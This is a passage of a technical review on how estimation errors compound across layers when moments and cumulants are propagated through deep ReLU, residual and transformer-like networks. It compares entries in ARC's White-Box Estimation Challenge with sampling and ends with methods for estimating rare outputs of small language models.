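In a residual ReLU network without biases, the squared size of a small change to the input grows exponentially with depth, but the mean square of the residual stream grows by the same factor. The change therefore keeps its size relative to the signal, as it does in a plain ReLU network with He initialisation. The correlation between two inputs also approaches 1 at a similar rate in both networks, with the gap shrinking as 1/l² at layer l.

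Scaling the branches by 1/√L changes this considerably. With σv²σw² = 2, the correlation between two independent inputs after 32 blocks is only about 0.25, compared with 0.97 in a plain network of 32 layers. The squared error in the means grows by a factor of

1 + (1/L)(1 − arccos(c)/π)

per block, where c is the current correlation. From the first block to the last it grows about 1.7-fold, while the variance of the stream doubles. About 85 per cent of the variance-normalised error therefore remains. In the plain network, only 25 per cent of an error from layer 4 remains at layer 32. Residual connections preserve early errors better than plain layers do. What helps the chain is that scaled branches introduce much smaller errors in the first place.

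Yang and Schoenholz also trained grids of networks on handwritten digits to see which initial weights worked best. For tanh networks, the largest weight variance that gave the best accuracy was inversely proportional to depth, as their gradient formula predicts. They conclude that fixed schemes such as He initialisation cannot be optimal for residual networks. The experiment tested training, not estimation, but it gives a practical reason to expect smaller weights in deeper networks.

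### Batch normalisation with skip connections

Normalising the input to each branch can also limit growth. Batch normalisation subtracts a neuron's average over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Labatie considers a network's sensitivity to noise relative to that of a simple rescaling that gives the output the same variance, and finds that batch normalisation and skip connections together change this relative sensitivity's behaviour from exponential to a power law, though neither is enough alone.

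A rough calculation explains the power law. Because each branch's input is normalised, every branch adds a similar amount to the stream, so the stream's mean square is about m when it reaches block m. Normalisation therefore divides the inherited squared error by m before the branch acts on it. If the branch passes on that squared error with gain 1, block m multiplies the total squared error by 1 + 1/m. Over 32 blocks, these factors multiply to 33, compared with 2³² if the factor had stayed at 2. Budzinskiy and colleagues' bound on rounding errors in transformers has gains of the same form.

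Batch normalisation also removes some errors from a chain of estimates if the batch represents the whole input distribution. Each normalised neuron then has mean 0 and variance 1 by construction, so errors in those two statistics disappear at that point in the branch. Errors in the correlations and higher cumulants remain. After training, however, networks usually replace the batch statistics with stored constants, so the normalisation becomes an ordinary linear step and errors pass through it.

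### Kuang and Lin's bound

Kuang and Lin prove a bound on the error of their whole chain, including residual layers. It measures error as a distance between the true output distribution and the chain's Gaussian, and has the form

error after layer k ≤ Cₖ × (error after layer k − 1) + new error in layer k.

Unrolling this gives the same kind of sum as the earlier error recursion, with these constants in place of the gains. The constant Cₖ depends on the norms of the layer's weight matrices and on the first four derivatives of its activation function, so the proof covers smooth functions such as GELU but not ReLU.

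For a fixed network, the fourth-power dependence on the input's standard deviation, described earlier, holds at any depth. Depth changes only the constant in front, but can make it enormous. An earlier version of the paper used Lipschitz constants, which make the size easy to estimate. If a layer has an identity skip and a branch whose activation slope never exceeds 1, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the norm of the branch's weight matrix. For wide random weights with variance 2/n, this bound is about 3.8, so an error from the first of 20 layers could grow by a factor of about 10¹¹. Scaling each branch by 1/20 reduces that factor to about 12.

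Kuang and Lin acknowledged in that version that the bound is loose. It has the same weakness as every product of norms. It also can't show any damping by an identity path, because that path's own constant is 1.

### Measurements on random networks and real data

The experiments measured the method's accuracy on 36 kinds of network, each with three inputs and one output. Some had 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons and the others had 20 hidden layers of 100. Half had identity skip connections. Some kept their random weights, while others were trained to fit ten random data points. Each kind was tested at three levels of input variance, making 108 test cases.

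Each method's score was its KL divergence from a Gaussian with the output's true mean and variance. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. For the largest input variance, the median divergence of linear propagation was about 340 times that of exact moment matching. For two versions of unscented propagation, the median ratios were 33 and 2,000. An earlier version of the paper described much larger typical advantages for moment matching, up to a millionfold. With small inputs, where linear propagation should do well, moment matching still had the lower divergence in all 32 cases where linear propagation gave a finite result.

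The earlier version includes detailed results for one small trained residual network with large input variance. Exact moment matching had a divergence of 0.0021, and treating the neurons in each layer as independent raised it to 0.058, about 28 times as much. On a separate measure of distance from the true output distribution, moment matching scored 0.111, while a Gaussian with the exact mean and variance scored 0.095. Most of moment matching's distance therefore came from approximating a non-Gaussian output with a Gaussian, not from errors in the mean and variance.

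These tests support the closure, but they provide little evidence about whether residual connections reduce accumulated error, because the summary figures pool residual and plain networks and the deeper networks are also narrower. The test scores are KL divergences, which combine errors in the mean and the variance, so they can't be compared directly with the mean squared errors from the contest.

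The method was also fast, taking 24 milliseconds for a residual GELU network with 20 hidden layers, compared with 878 milliseconds for 65,536 quasi-Monte Carlo samples. Its speed advantage over a fixed number of samples shrinks in wider networks, as with any covariance propagation.

The test on real data used eleven regression datasets, with fixed inputs and uncertain weights, as in a Bayesian neural network. On the two datasets that Kuang and Lin highlight, the covariance series of Wright and colleagues became more accurate with each added term, up to five, and exact moment matching was even more accurate. But these networks had only one hidden layer, so the test provides no evidence about how errors build up with depth.

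### Layer normalisation

Transformers usually use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. For each input separately, it takes the n activations in a layer, subtracts their average m and divides by their standard deviation s:

(xᵢ − m)/s.

Layer normalisation usually then applies a learned scale and shift to each neuron. Multiplying all the activations by 1.01 also multiplies m and s by 1.01, so the normalised activations do not change. Layer normalisation therefore removes an error that multiplies all the activations by the same factor, such as the shared overestimate in the 32-layer chain, or that shifts them all by the same amount.

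Errors in direction, which change the activations relative to one another, survive layer normalisation. To first order, normalising a layer of width n removes only two of the n directions an error can have, so at width 256 a random error loses less than 1 per cent of its relative squared size.

The position of the normalisation also affects how errors compound. Many transformers normalise only the input to each branch, not the stream itself. An error in the stream's scale then doesn't affect the branch output, but adding that output to the stream turns part of the scale error into an error of direction. Suppose the stream and the branch output are equally long and at right angles, and the estimate of the stream is 1 per cent too long while that of the branch output is correct. The estimated sum is then about 0.5 per cent too long and also has an error of about 0.5 per cent at right angles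 to the true sum. A later normalisation removes only the error in length. Normalising after each addition avoids this because it corrects the stream's scale before the next block adds to it.

A chain of estimates must also include the effect of the normalisation, which introduces a new error. Each input has its own s, and the average of xᵢ/s is not generally the average of xᵢ divided by a typical s. For 256 independent standard Gaussian activations, the average of 1/s is about 0.3 per cent higher than the value calculated from the average of s². This error is small in a wide layer, but it has the same sign every time. It grows if the activations are strongly correlated, because s then varies more from input to input.

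### Attention

The other part of a transformer block is attention, which combines information from different positions in a text by taking a weighted average of their vectors. The weights come from softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Kuang and Lin say that their exact formulas don't extend to softmax and that the problem is apparently still open.

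Even with the correct average weights, a chained estimate must also account for how the weights vary with the vectors they multiply, since both depend on the same residual stream. Suppose a weight equals Φ(s) and the value it multiplies equals s, where s is now a standard Gaussian number. The average weight is 0.5 and the average value is 0, so the presumption of independence gives 0 for the average of their product, while the true average is 0.28.

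None of the chain measurements described so far includes a complete transformer block. Kuang and Lin's residual networks had neither attention nor layer normalisation, and Budzinskiy and colleagues measured only rounding errors in GPT-2 XL. A chain through such a block would have to estimate averages over a whole distribution of texts, with closures for softmax, layer normalisation and the products inside attention.

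## Ways to keep errors from building up

In the recursion eₗ ≈ Gₗeₗ₋₁ + dₗ, the gain Gₗ depends mainly on the network's weights, which an estimator cannot change. It can reduce the new error dₗ by using a better closure, or correct its estimate by subtracting a prediction of the error that has already built up. A few sample runs of the network can also help, because they give direct information about the true activations.

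Entrants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge tried all of these on the 32-layer networks used in its first phase. Their write-ups, like those cited earlier, are not peer-reviewed.

### A compact form of the fourth cumulant

Raising K is the direct way to shrink the per-layer error, but it soon takes too much computation. At width 256 there are about 4.3 billion fourth-order cumulants, and even ARC's factorised K = 4 needs roughly 100 times the computation the contest allows. Cipo's *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks* describes the SSC response closure, an approximation by Team Puffi that needs less computation.

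The idea comes from cosmology, where a density wave longer than the surveyed region changes the variance of everything inside it at once. Suppose several variables are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix C + δB, where δ is a random number with mean 0 and variance s² that all the variables share. For any fixed δ the distribution is Gaussian, but averaged over δ it has the fourth cumulant

κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ, Xₘ) = s²(BᵢⱼBₖₘ + BᵢₖBⱼₘ + BᵢₘBⱼₖ).

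A single matrix B therefore determines every fourth-order cumulant. For one variable with B = 1, the formula gives 3s², three times the variance of the variance, which matches the earlier random-weight formula.

SSC carries the means, the covariances, a compressed form of the third cumulants and up to four matrices like B. It combines the matrices into an estimate of the fourth cumulant using a small table of coefficients. At each layer, SSC computes exactly how the weights change all these quantities. It then uses a Hermite expansion to estimate the effect of the ReLU, and builds new matrices from the updated statistics. Four symmetric matrices contain about 130,000 distinct numbers, compared with billions for the full fourth cumulant.

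The formula is exact only for the cosmological model. Team Puffi fitted the coefficients to fourth cumulants measured in random networks, and some combinations are negative, which is impossible for a real mixture of Gaussians. The submitted version also includes several smaller corrections, one of which uses a small neural network to predict drift in the means of later layers.

On 30 new networks, SSC's error at layer 32 was 77.2 per cent lower than that of factorised K = 3 (95 per cent interval 69 to 83) and 48.2 per cent lower than that of K = 4 (30 to 59). According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, switching off the response matrices raises SSC's error from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.7 × 10⁻⁶. The K = 3 error on these networks was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so SSC's other changes remove about a third of that error and the matrices remove most of the rest.

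SSC's error also grows more slowly with depth. Cipo fitted this error between layers 8 and 32 to a power of depth and found an exponent of 2.2, compared with the 2.7 and 4.1 given earlier for K = 3 and K = 4. All three exponents describe the variance-normalised error, so the exponents for K = 3 and K = 4 are close to the conjectured 3 and 4, and these networks don't show the faster growth that Kwon found in three networks.

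SSC is still less accurate than sampling. Its error was about three times that of plain Monte Carlo with the full budget. SSC uses only half that budget, so at equal computation its error would be about 1.5 times sampling's.

A later experiment suggests that the coefficients could be improved. Team Puffi refitted them to predict the correction to the next layer's means instead of the fourth cumulants. In an earlier version of the method, this reduced the final error by 13.6 per cent overall and lowered it on 26 of the 30 networks.

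### Training the whole chain

Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, takes this approach further by training the closure for its effect on the final averages. His chain carries the means, the average product of every pair of activations, and the third cumulants κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ), which involve only two different neurons. Each neuron also has 32 extra numbers, and training determines how the chain uses them. He trained the chain's 392,000 parameters on about 499,000 random networks, backpropagating through all 32 layers.

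The trained chain had an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the contest, about a quarter of the error of a plain Gaussian chain. The trained chain takes as much arithmetic as 6,130 sample runs. With that many runs, quasi-Monte Carlo has an error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, about four times lower than the trained chain's.

To find the limits of this design, Pepper supplied true values to a closely related version at every layer.

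| True values supplied at every layer | Final mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Means | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average products | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Means and average products | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Replacing the estimated means with the true ones barely helps in Pepper's chain, whereas it removed 97 per cent of the error in Henry's. Part of the reason may be that Pepper's chain stores average products instead of covariances. The covariance of two neurons is their average product minus the product of their means, so replacing the means also changes every covariance.

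Training can also make errors offset one another. One learned component made the average products less accurate but improved the final means. With that component in place, replacing the estimated products with the true ones raised the final error from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

With the true means and average products, the chain would beat quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7 at equal arithmetic. But the errors in the chain's estimates of these quantities depend on third cumulants. Carrying all the third cumulants would take between 1.4 and 3.4 times the whole budget, and carrying only the two-neuron subset gave inaccurate values. In the deeper layers, these values explained about 50 per cent of the variation in the true ones, compared with 93 per cent when the chain carried every third cumulant.

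Pepper trained additional networks to correct the subset, which raised the explained share to about 75 per cent when tested with exact inputs. In the full chain, however, the lowest error was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, hardly below the starting value. Blending in true values until the explained share reached only 71 per cent gave a lower error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The explained share is therefore a poor guide to how much a correction will help.

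The most elaborate part of the design, an attention network for correcting pairs of neurons, accounted for 61 per cent of the chain's computation, but removing it changed the error by only 0.02 per cent.

### Removing the shared overestimate

A much simpler correction rescales the final answer to remove the shared overestimate mentioned earlier. In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, pscamillo (2026) compared covariance propagation with the true averages on 100 networks. The best single multiplier for the estimates averaged 0.9916, with a standard deviation of 0.0027 between networks. Applying it reduced the mean squared error from 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

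The multiplier also works on networks not used to fit it. In each of five different splits, pscamillo fitted it on 80 networks and tested it on the other 20. The fitted multiplier stayed within about 0.0001 of 0.9921, and the error on the test networks fell by a factor of 2.7 to 3.6.

The layers do not contribute equally to the overestimate, so the 0.026 per cent per layer calculated earlier is only an average. pscamillo found that the best multiplier is exactly 1 at the first layer, falls with depth and levels off near 0.992. Because ReLU layers do not shrink a scaling error, the levelling off means that the later layers add little new overestimate. This is plausible, because few neurons in those layers switch between active and inactive.

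The remaining error is hard to predict in the later layers. pscamillo trained several standard machine-learning models to predict it from the chain's statistics and the exact skewness and kurtosis of each neuron. The models explained 94 per cent of the variation in the error at layer 2 but none by the last layers. The error is also spread across many directions, with 46 needed to capture 95 per cent of its squared size.

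pscamillo also reports that the multiplier does as well as third-order cumulant propagation. On 12 networks, the rescaled chain had an error of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for K = 3, which took about 500 times as long. That comparison is doubtful, because Team Puffi's K = 3 error, on 30 networks, was less than half that of the rescaled chain on pscamillo's 100.

### Fitting corrections to the chain's own errors

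If errors can no longer be predicted by the time they reach the last layer, correction has to start earlier. Henry adds a correction after every layer of covariance propagation. Each correction is a weighted sum of features calculated from the chain's statistics and from third and fourth cumulants measured in 4,096 sample runs. Each layer has 16 coefficients, for a total of 512.

A correction fitted by giving a layer's closure exact inputs and comparing the output with the truth corrects only the new error dₗ. In use, the layer also inherits an error from the layers below. Corrections that work on exact inputs can make the whole chain worse, as the earlier measurements showed.

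Henry therefore fits the layers in order. He runs the corrected chain on 40 training networks through layer l − 1, applies the next closure, and fits the correction to the difference between the result and the truth, which includes both the new error and the error inherited from earlier layers. DAgger, a method in imitation learning, uses the same idea by training a model on the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

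The two-neuron network shows why it matters which inputs a correction is fitted on. Suppose we correct the estimated means but not the variances. After the second layer, we subtract 0.026 from 0.824 to get the correct mean of 0.798, but the estimated variance is still 0.308 instead of 0.363. From these inputs, the third layer's closure gives a mean of 0.817, which is 0.019 too high. A correction fitted on exact inputs would subtract 0.026, the closure's error on those inputs, and leave the estimate 0.007 too low. A correction fitted on the chain's own statistics would subtract the right amount, 0.019.

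With new random draws for the sample runs, Henry's corrected chain had an average error of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 8.4 times lower than plain covariance propagation. The error was 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ on 56 networks not used to design the method, so the improvement didn't come from overfitting to a few networks.

But the corrected chain needs samples and uses them inefficiently. If a single run has a variance of 0.035, as Kwon measured, averaging the outputs of the same 4,096 runs would give an error of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. The corrected chain's extra computation reduces this error only slightly.

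About half of the remaining error comes from noise in the measured cumulants. Using 16 times as many samples to measure them roughly halved the total error, but averaging that many runs would reduce the sampling error 16-fold. Henry also tried calculating the third cumulants from the weights, but these values had a relative error of 43 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the sampled ones, and made the corrections about 4.5 times less accurate.

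Henry's view that a chain tolerates noise better than bias may not hold for every chain. Pepper gave a chain the true third cumulants plus random noise as large as the chain's usual error in them. The final error rose 28-fold, and further training did not repair it. This noise may have been more harmful than Henry's because Pepper generated it independently of everything else in the chain. Henry's measured cumulants all came from the same real runs, and he had fitted his corrections with their noise present.

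### Weighting the chain against sample runs

Instead of using samples to repair a chain, one can take a weighted average of the chain's estimate and the sample average. Suppose the chain has squared error b² and the average of N runs has variance v/N. The chain's error is fixed for a given network, so it is uncorrelated with the sampling noise. The best weight for the chain is then

(v/N)/(b² + v/N),

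and the combined squared error is b²(v/N)/(b² + v/N), which is lower than either error alone. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, Kwon's write-up, uses this rule. Since b² is unknown, the method estimates it from the average squared difference between the chain and the samples, minus the part that sampling noise explains.

The table shows how much this should help with v = 0.035 and b² = 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ for plain covariance propagation and 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the rescaled version.

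| Sample runs | Error of sampling alone | Reduction with plain chain | Reduction with rescaled chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 53% | 72% |
| 4,096 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12% | 25% |
| 65,000 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1% | 2% |

More runs reduce the sampling error but not the chain's error, so the chain soon adds almost nothing. With the full budget of about 65,000 runs, the chain's squared error would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to halve the total error. None of the sample-free chains described here is nearly that accurate.

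### Using a middle layer as a control variate

A chain is more accurate in the middle of the network than at the end, and Kwon found a way to use this. Every sample run also produces the activations of layer 6. If the runs happen to give averages at layer 6 that are too high, we can predict the effect on their averages at layer 32 and subtract it. The estimate is

S₃₂ − β(S₆ − C₆),

where S₃₂ and S₆ are sample averages at the two layers and C₆ is the chain's estimate of the true average at layer 6. The matrix β, fitted on the sample runs, predicts how differences at layer 6 affect layer 32. Statisticians call the layer-6 activations a control variate.

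The error of this estimate is

(noise in S₃₂ − β × noise in S₆) + β × (error in C₆).

The bracketed term is smaller than the original sampling noise if the two layers' fluctuations are correlated, and it shrinks further with more runs. The last term does not shrink, so the chain's bias again limits the gain.

This creates a trade-off in the choice of layer. At the first layer the chain is exact, but fluctuations there correlate only weakly with the output. The *technique census* reports that using exact first-layer averages made results slightly worse. The correlation is much stronger near the end, and according to Kwon's tests, perfectly known averages at the second-to-last layer would reduce the variance 110-fold. However, the chain's estimates there are too biased to use.

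At layer 6, the method reduced the sampling variance about 2.4-fold on networks not used to develop it. With 6,000 runs, Kwon's nominated entry had an error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, whereas plain sampling would have an error of about 5.8 × 10⁻⁶. The contest's score multiplies the error by the share of the compute budget used, counting any share below 10 per cent as 10 per cent. Kwon reports a score 2.0 times better than that of the organisers' Monte Carlo reference.

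In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi combined a similar correction with much better sampling. Their estimator replaces random inputs with 66,048 evenly spread directions and uses a fitted chain to estimate the averages at layer 9. The correction reduced the final error by 17.6 per cent, from 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. The entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, one of the best results among methods with a published description.

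The gain is much smaller than Kwon's, partly because there was less sampling error to remove. Evenly spread inputs already cancel much of the variation that a control variate would predict. The remaining sampling error is also about 19 times smaller than that of Kwon's 6,000 runs, so the same bias in the chain matters far more. Team Puffi apply only 75 per cent of the predicted correction, which limits the effect of errors in the chain and in the fitted response.

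### Which methods carry over to other networks

The methods differ greatly in how much they rely on data from the contest's type of network. The errors in the table come from different sets of networks, so small differences between the errors mean little.

| Method | Constants fitted in advance | Runs per network | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled covariance propagation | 1 | none | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
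| Pepper's trained chain | 392,000 | none | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Henry's layer corrections | 512 | 4,096 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SSC | tables for each layer and a small neural network | none | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Kwon's control variate | chain corrections for each layer and a few settings | 6,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Team Puffi's hybrid | 90 in the chain, plus settings | 66,048 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The weighting rule and the control variate carry over most easily to other networks. The weighting rule can work on any network for which some chain is reasonably accurate at the output, while the control variate can work if a chain is reasonably accurate at a middle layer. The matrix β comes from runs of the network itself, so computing it doesn't require a collection of similar networks. However, the chains that Kwon and Team Puffi use to supply the middle-layer averages contain constants fitted to random networks.

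Team Puffi's sampling method is more specialised. It handles the length of the input vector exactly by using the fact that doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles every activation. That step would fail with biases or another activation function.

The multiplier of 0.992 is specific to one shape of network and would have to be measured again for each new architecture. pscamillo found that the multiplier doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, as expected for ReLU networks without biases, but that the overestimate grows with depth and shrinks with width.

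Henry's fitting procedure is general, but his coefficients would need refitting for other kinds of network. This requires many networks with similar statistics and known averages, which are easy to produce when the weights are random. Pepper's chain has the same requirement on a much larger scale. SSC's formula for the fourth cumulant could apply elsewhere with new coefficients, though Cipo leaves open whether it works for other widths, biases, residual connections or trained weights.

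### ARC's expectation and the second phase

When ARC announced the contest, it said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, as its results for very wide networks suggest. Its prize guidelines for algorithmic contributions also favour such methods over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants. However, AIcrowd reports that the best-performing methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling.

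The failures don't refute ARC's expectation. Kwon tested and rejected about 20 methods but says this doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. Pepper says "no, not yet" on whether his approach can beat sampling, but his test with true values shows that an accurate enough chain would beat it. The first-phase networks are also far from the wide limit in which ARC's theorems apply. It remains open whether a sample-free method can match sampling at any depth.

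The scoring rule also limits the reward for a better chain. The *technique census* reports that the entrant trim_qewas gave a chain the true means and covariances at every layer. Its contest score was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, less than twice as good as that of Team Puffi's hybrid. A chain gets no extra credit for using less than 10 per cent of the budget.

Chained estimates should work better on the second phase's networks, which are wider and shallower (1,024 wide and 16 layers deep). AIcrowd chose this shape to make cumulant propagation more competitive, though it still expects depth to be a challenge. The budget of about 2.2 × 10¹² operations again allows roughly 65,000 sample runs.

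By rough extrapolation, this change could reverse the first-phase result. On Team Puffi's 30 networks, the error of K = 3 was about 13 times that of plain sampling with the full budget. The ratio of depth to width is now eight times smaller, which under the conjectured formula would divide the K = 3 error by 8³, or 512, making it about a fortieth of sampling's. The factorised version would need about 16 times as much computation as before, but the budget is 8 times larger, so it would use roughly three-quarters of the budget instead of 37 per cent.

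This estimate assumes that the conjecture holds for both depth and width, and Team Puffi's networks tested only depth. Better sampling methods would also narrow the gap. But Henry's later comparison is consistent with the estimate, since at width 1,024 sampling did not overtake his analytic method even at 48 layers.

The second phase offers $100,000 in prizes, up from $50,000 in the first, and ARC's award for the best algorithmic contribution rises from $10,000 to $20,000. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating first-phase entries on private networks when it opened the second phase. Second-phase submissions close on 17 October 2026, and write-ups are due a week later. According to a participant's post under the announcement, the winners will be named on 15 November.

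## What changes in trained networks

The networks in the contest and in ARC's theorems had random weights. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, because it adjusts each weight according to the activations that reach it and the layers that follow. The earlier calculations of how errors grow in random networks don't allow for this, because they assume that the weights carrying an error into the next layer are unrelated to the error.

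In a random network, if the estimates for a layer are all too high by the same amount, most of the errors cancel in the next weighted sum. Training can change the weights so that the errors cancel completely or not at all. For example, with 256 equal errors and weights of 1/16 or −1/16, the squared error is zero if exactly half the weights are positive. If all the weights are positive, it is 256 times the average for random signs. Training can therefore make a chain of estimates more or less accurate, and we can't predict which from the theory of random networks.

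### A neuron that depends on a discarded cumulant

Training can also make the output depend on a term that the closure sets to zero. Consider a layer of 256 neurons in which the activation of neuron i is

hᵢ = s/16 + gᵢ.

The gᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, while all the neurons share s, which equals 2 with probability 1/5 and −½ otherwise. It therefore has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 1.5. We let the activations be negative to keep the arithmetic simple. The shared part of each activation is small, so any two neurons have a covariance of only 1/256, or about 0.0039, and any three have a joint third cumulant of 1.5/16³, or about 0.0004.

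Now suppose training has given the next layer equal weights of 1/16, so that it computes t = (h₁ + … + h₂₅₆)/16, and the network's output is

ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(−t − 1).

The sum t equals s plus a standard Gaussian, so it has mean 0, variance 2 and the same third cumulant as s, 1.5. Covariance propagation gets the mean and variance right but treats t as Gaussian, and therefore symmetric. It estimates an average of 0.200 for each ReLU and 0 for the output. The true ReLU averages are 0.240 and 0.158, so the true average output is their difference, 0.082.

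Replacing s with −s leaves every mean and covariance unchanged but reverses the sign of the third cumulants. The true average output becomes −0.082, while covariance propagation still gives 0. A last layer with a weight of 12 would scale the true averages for s and −s to roughly 1 and −1, so the sign of a third cumulant of size 0.0004 would determine the sign of the average output.

If the weights of 1/16 had random signs, the third cumulant of t would typically be about 0.001 instead of 1.5, and the average output would be within about 0.0001 of zero, so dropping the third cumulants would be harmless. For the trained weights, the leading third-cumulant correction gives 0.055, which has the correct sign and about two-thirds of the correct magnitude.

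### Small trained classifiers

In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) constructed a classification task with the same difficulty. The inputs are pairs of numbers from two classes that have identical means and covariances but opposite third cumulants. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers learned to classify about 96 per cent of the inputs correctly.

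Covariance propagation can also be used to train networks without running any examples. It estimates the mean and variance of the output for each class, and the weights are adjusted to reduce the loss calculated from those estimates. This is possible because the average squared error depends only on the output's mean and variance. On this task, networks trained this way did no better than chance. Adding the third cumulants of the inputs to the first layer's calculation almost closed the gap, even though the later layers still used only means and covariances. The first layer can turn a difference in skew into a difference in means, which the later layers can use.

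The same approach worked fairly well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Networks with one to four hidden layers of 100 neurons reached about 94 per cent accuracy with ordinary training. When Fischer and colleagues replaced the training images with Gaussian samples that had the same mean and covariance for each digit, accuracy on real images fell by 2.4 percentage points. Training on the chain's estimates lowered it by a further 0.9 points. Most of the loss therefore came from simplifying the input rather than from the Gaussian closure in the hidden layers.

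However, this experiment doesn't measure the chain's error on an ordinarily trained network. Training on the chain's estimates favours weights for which those estimates are useful, much as IBP training favours weights that keep interval bounds narrow. A network trained on real images can use dependencies that the chain omits. ARC has also used estimates of this kind, from cumulant propagation, to train one network to imitate another. It presents this as a proof of concept because the method did not outperform ordinary training.

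On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the chain's estimates reached 37.6 per cent accuracy, slightly above the 34.8 per cent from training on images. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these fully connected networks mostly use Gaussian statistics, because each first-layer neuron sums 3,072 input values, which suppresses the higher cumulants. But ordinary classifiers with better architectures exceed 95 per cent on this dataset. If they do so with statistics that fully connected networks miss, covariance propagation is probably least accurate on the networks that perform best.

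Fischer and colleagues tested the chained estimates directly on networks trained for a simpler task. The inputs form four round Gaussian clusters at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite clusters share a label. The trained networks averaged 97.0 per cent accuracy, compared with a best possible 97.5 per cent. The researchers ran a separate chain for each cluster, combined the predicted output distributions, and compared the result with the actual outputs across 50 networks. The mismatch was small but grew slightly with depth, which they attribute to errors accumulating across layers. It was larger in trained networks than in random ones.

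These conditions suit the chain because each cluster is exactly Gaussian. If we instead describe each class as a whole, both classes have mean 0 and the same variances, and they differ only in the covariance between the two inputs (0.25 or −0.25). Mean propagation would then give the same estimate for both classes. When we divide the inputs into clusters, the classes differ in their cluster means, which even the simplest chain propagates.

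Fischer and colleagues also derive conditions under which a wide trained network stays close to Gaussian. Individual weights must be of order 1/√n, correlations between neurons must be of order 1/n, and different neurons in the next layer must respond to nearly uncorrelated combinations of activations. The derivation starts from pre-activations that are already nearly Gaussian. In the example above, the weights and correlations are small enough, but the shared number s carries a skew from earlier in the network, and the equal weights preserve it.

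### Rare outputs of language models

The probability of a rare event is harder to estimate because it depends on the tails of a distribution. In random MLPs, ARC found that cumulant propagation was sometimes accurate to within 30 per cent even when the probability was 100 times too small for sampling to measure with similar computation. For trained language models, ARC has so far tested a different kind of method, which makes its approximation near the end of the network and so avoids a long chain of estimates.

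Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be a transformer's top prediction for the next token. The transformers had one, two or four layers and were trained on web text and computer code. They tested eight kinds of random input, including strings of English words and fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

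Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more likely, then reduce the weight of each success to compensate. One changes the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that together produce the target.

The other two methods are forms of what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the model calculates its scores. It splits each set of activations into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated. QLD then treats the two as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, which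 turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial samples that produce the target.

The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input. The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
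| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Input search, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Input search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods did better than QLD at every depth, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than a constant guess. QLD's advantage over the constant guess fell from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

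QLD uses real activations, so earlier layers contribute only sampling error. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the search methods. They attribute this limit to the independence assumption. One false assumption was therefore enough to limit accuracy, and a full chain would make at least one in every layer. But this result concerns tail probabilities and doesn't show that a chain would estimate an average equally badly.

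In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs and found that QLD's estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Making QLD's two parts uncorrelated doesn't make them independent, and activations in language models often have a few directions with extreme values.

Their own method also works on the final activations, but reaches the rare event in stages. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁶ could be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the artificial activations that come closest to producing the target, copies them, and randomly moves the copies before the next stage. The estimate is the product of the proportions that pass each stage.

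The method requires a formula for the distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu use a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. When they tuned the method, Gaussian versions typically had a loss about five times higher. The formula treats directions in activation space as independent, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to its poor fit in the tails.

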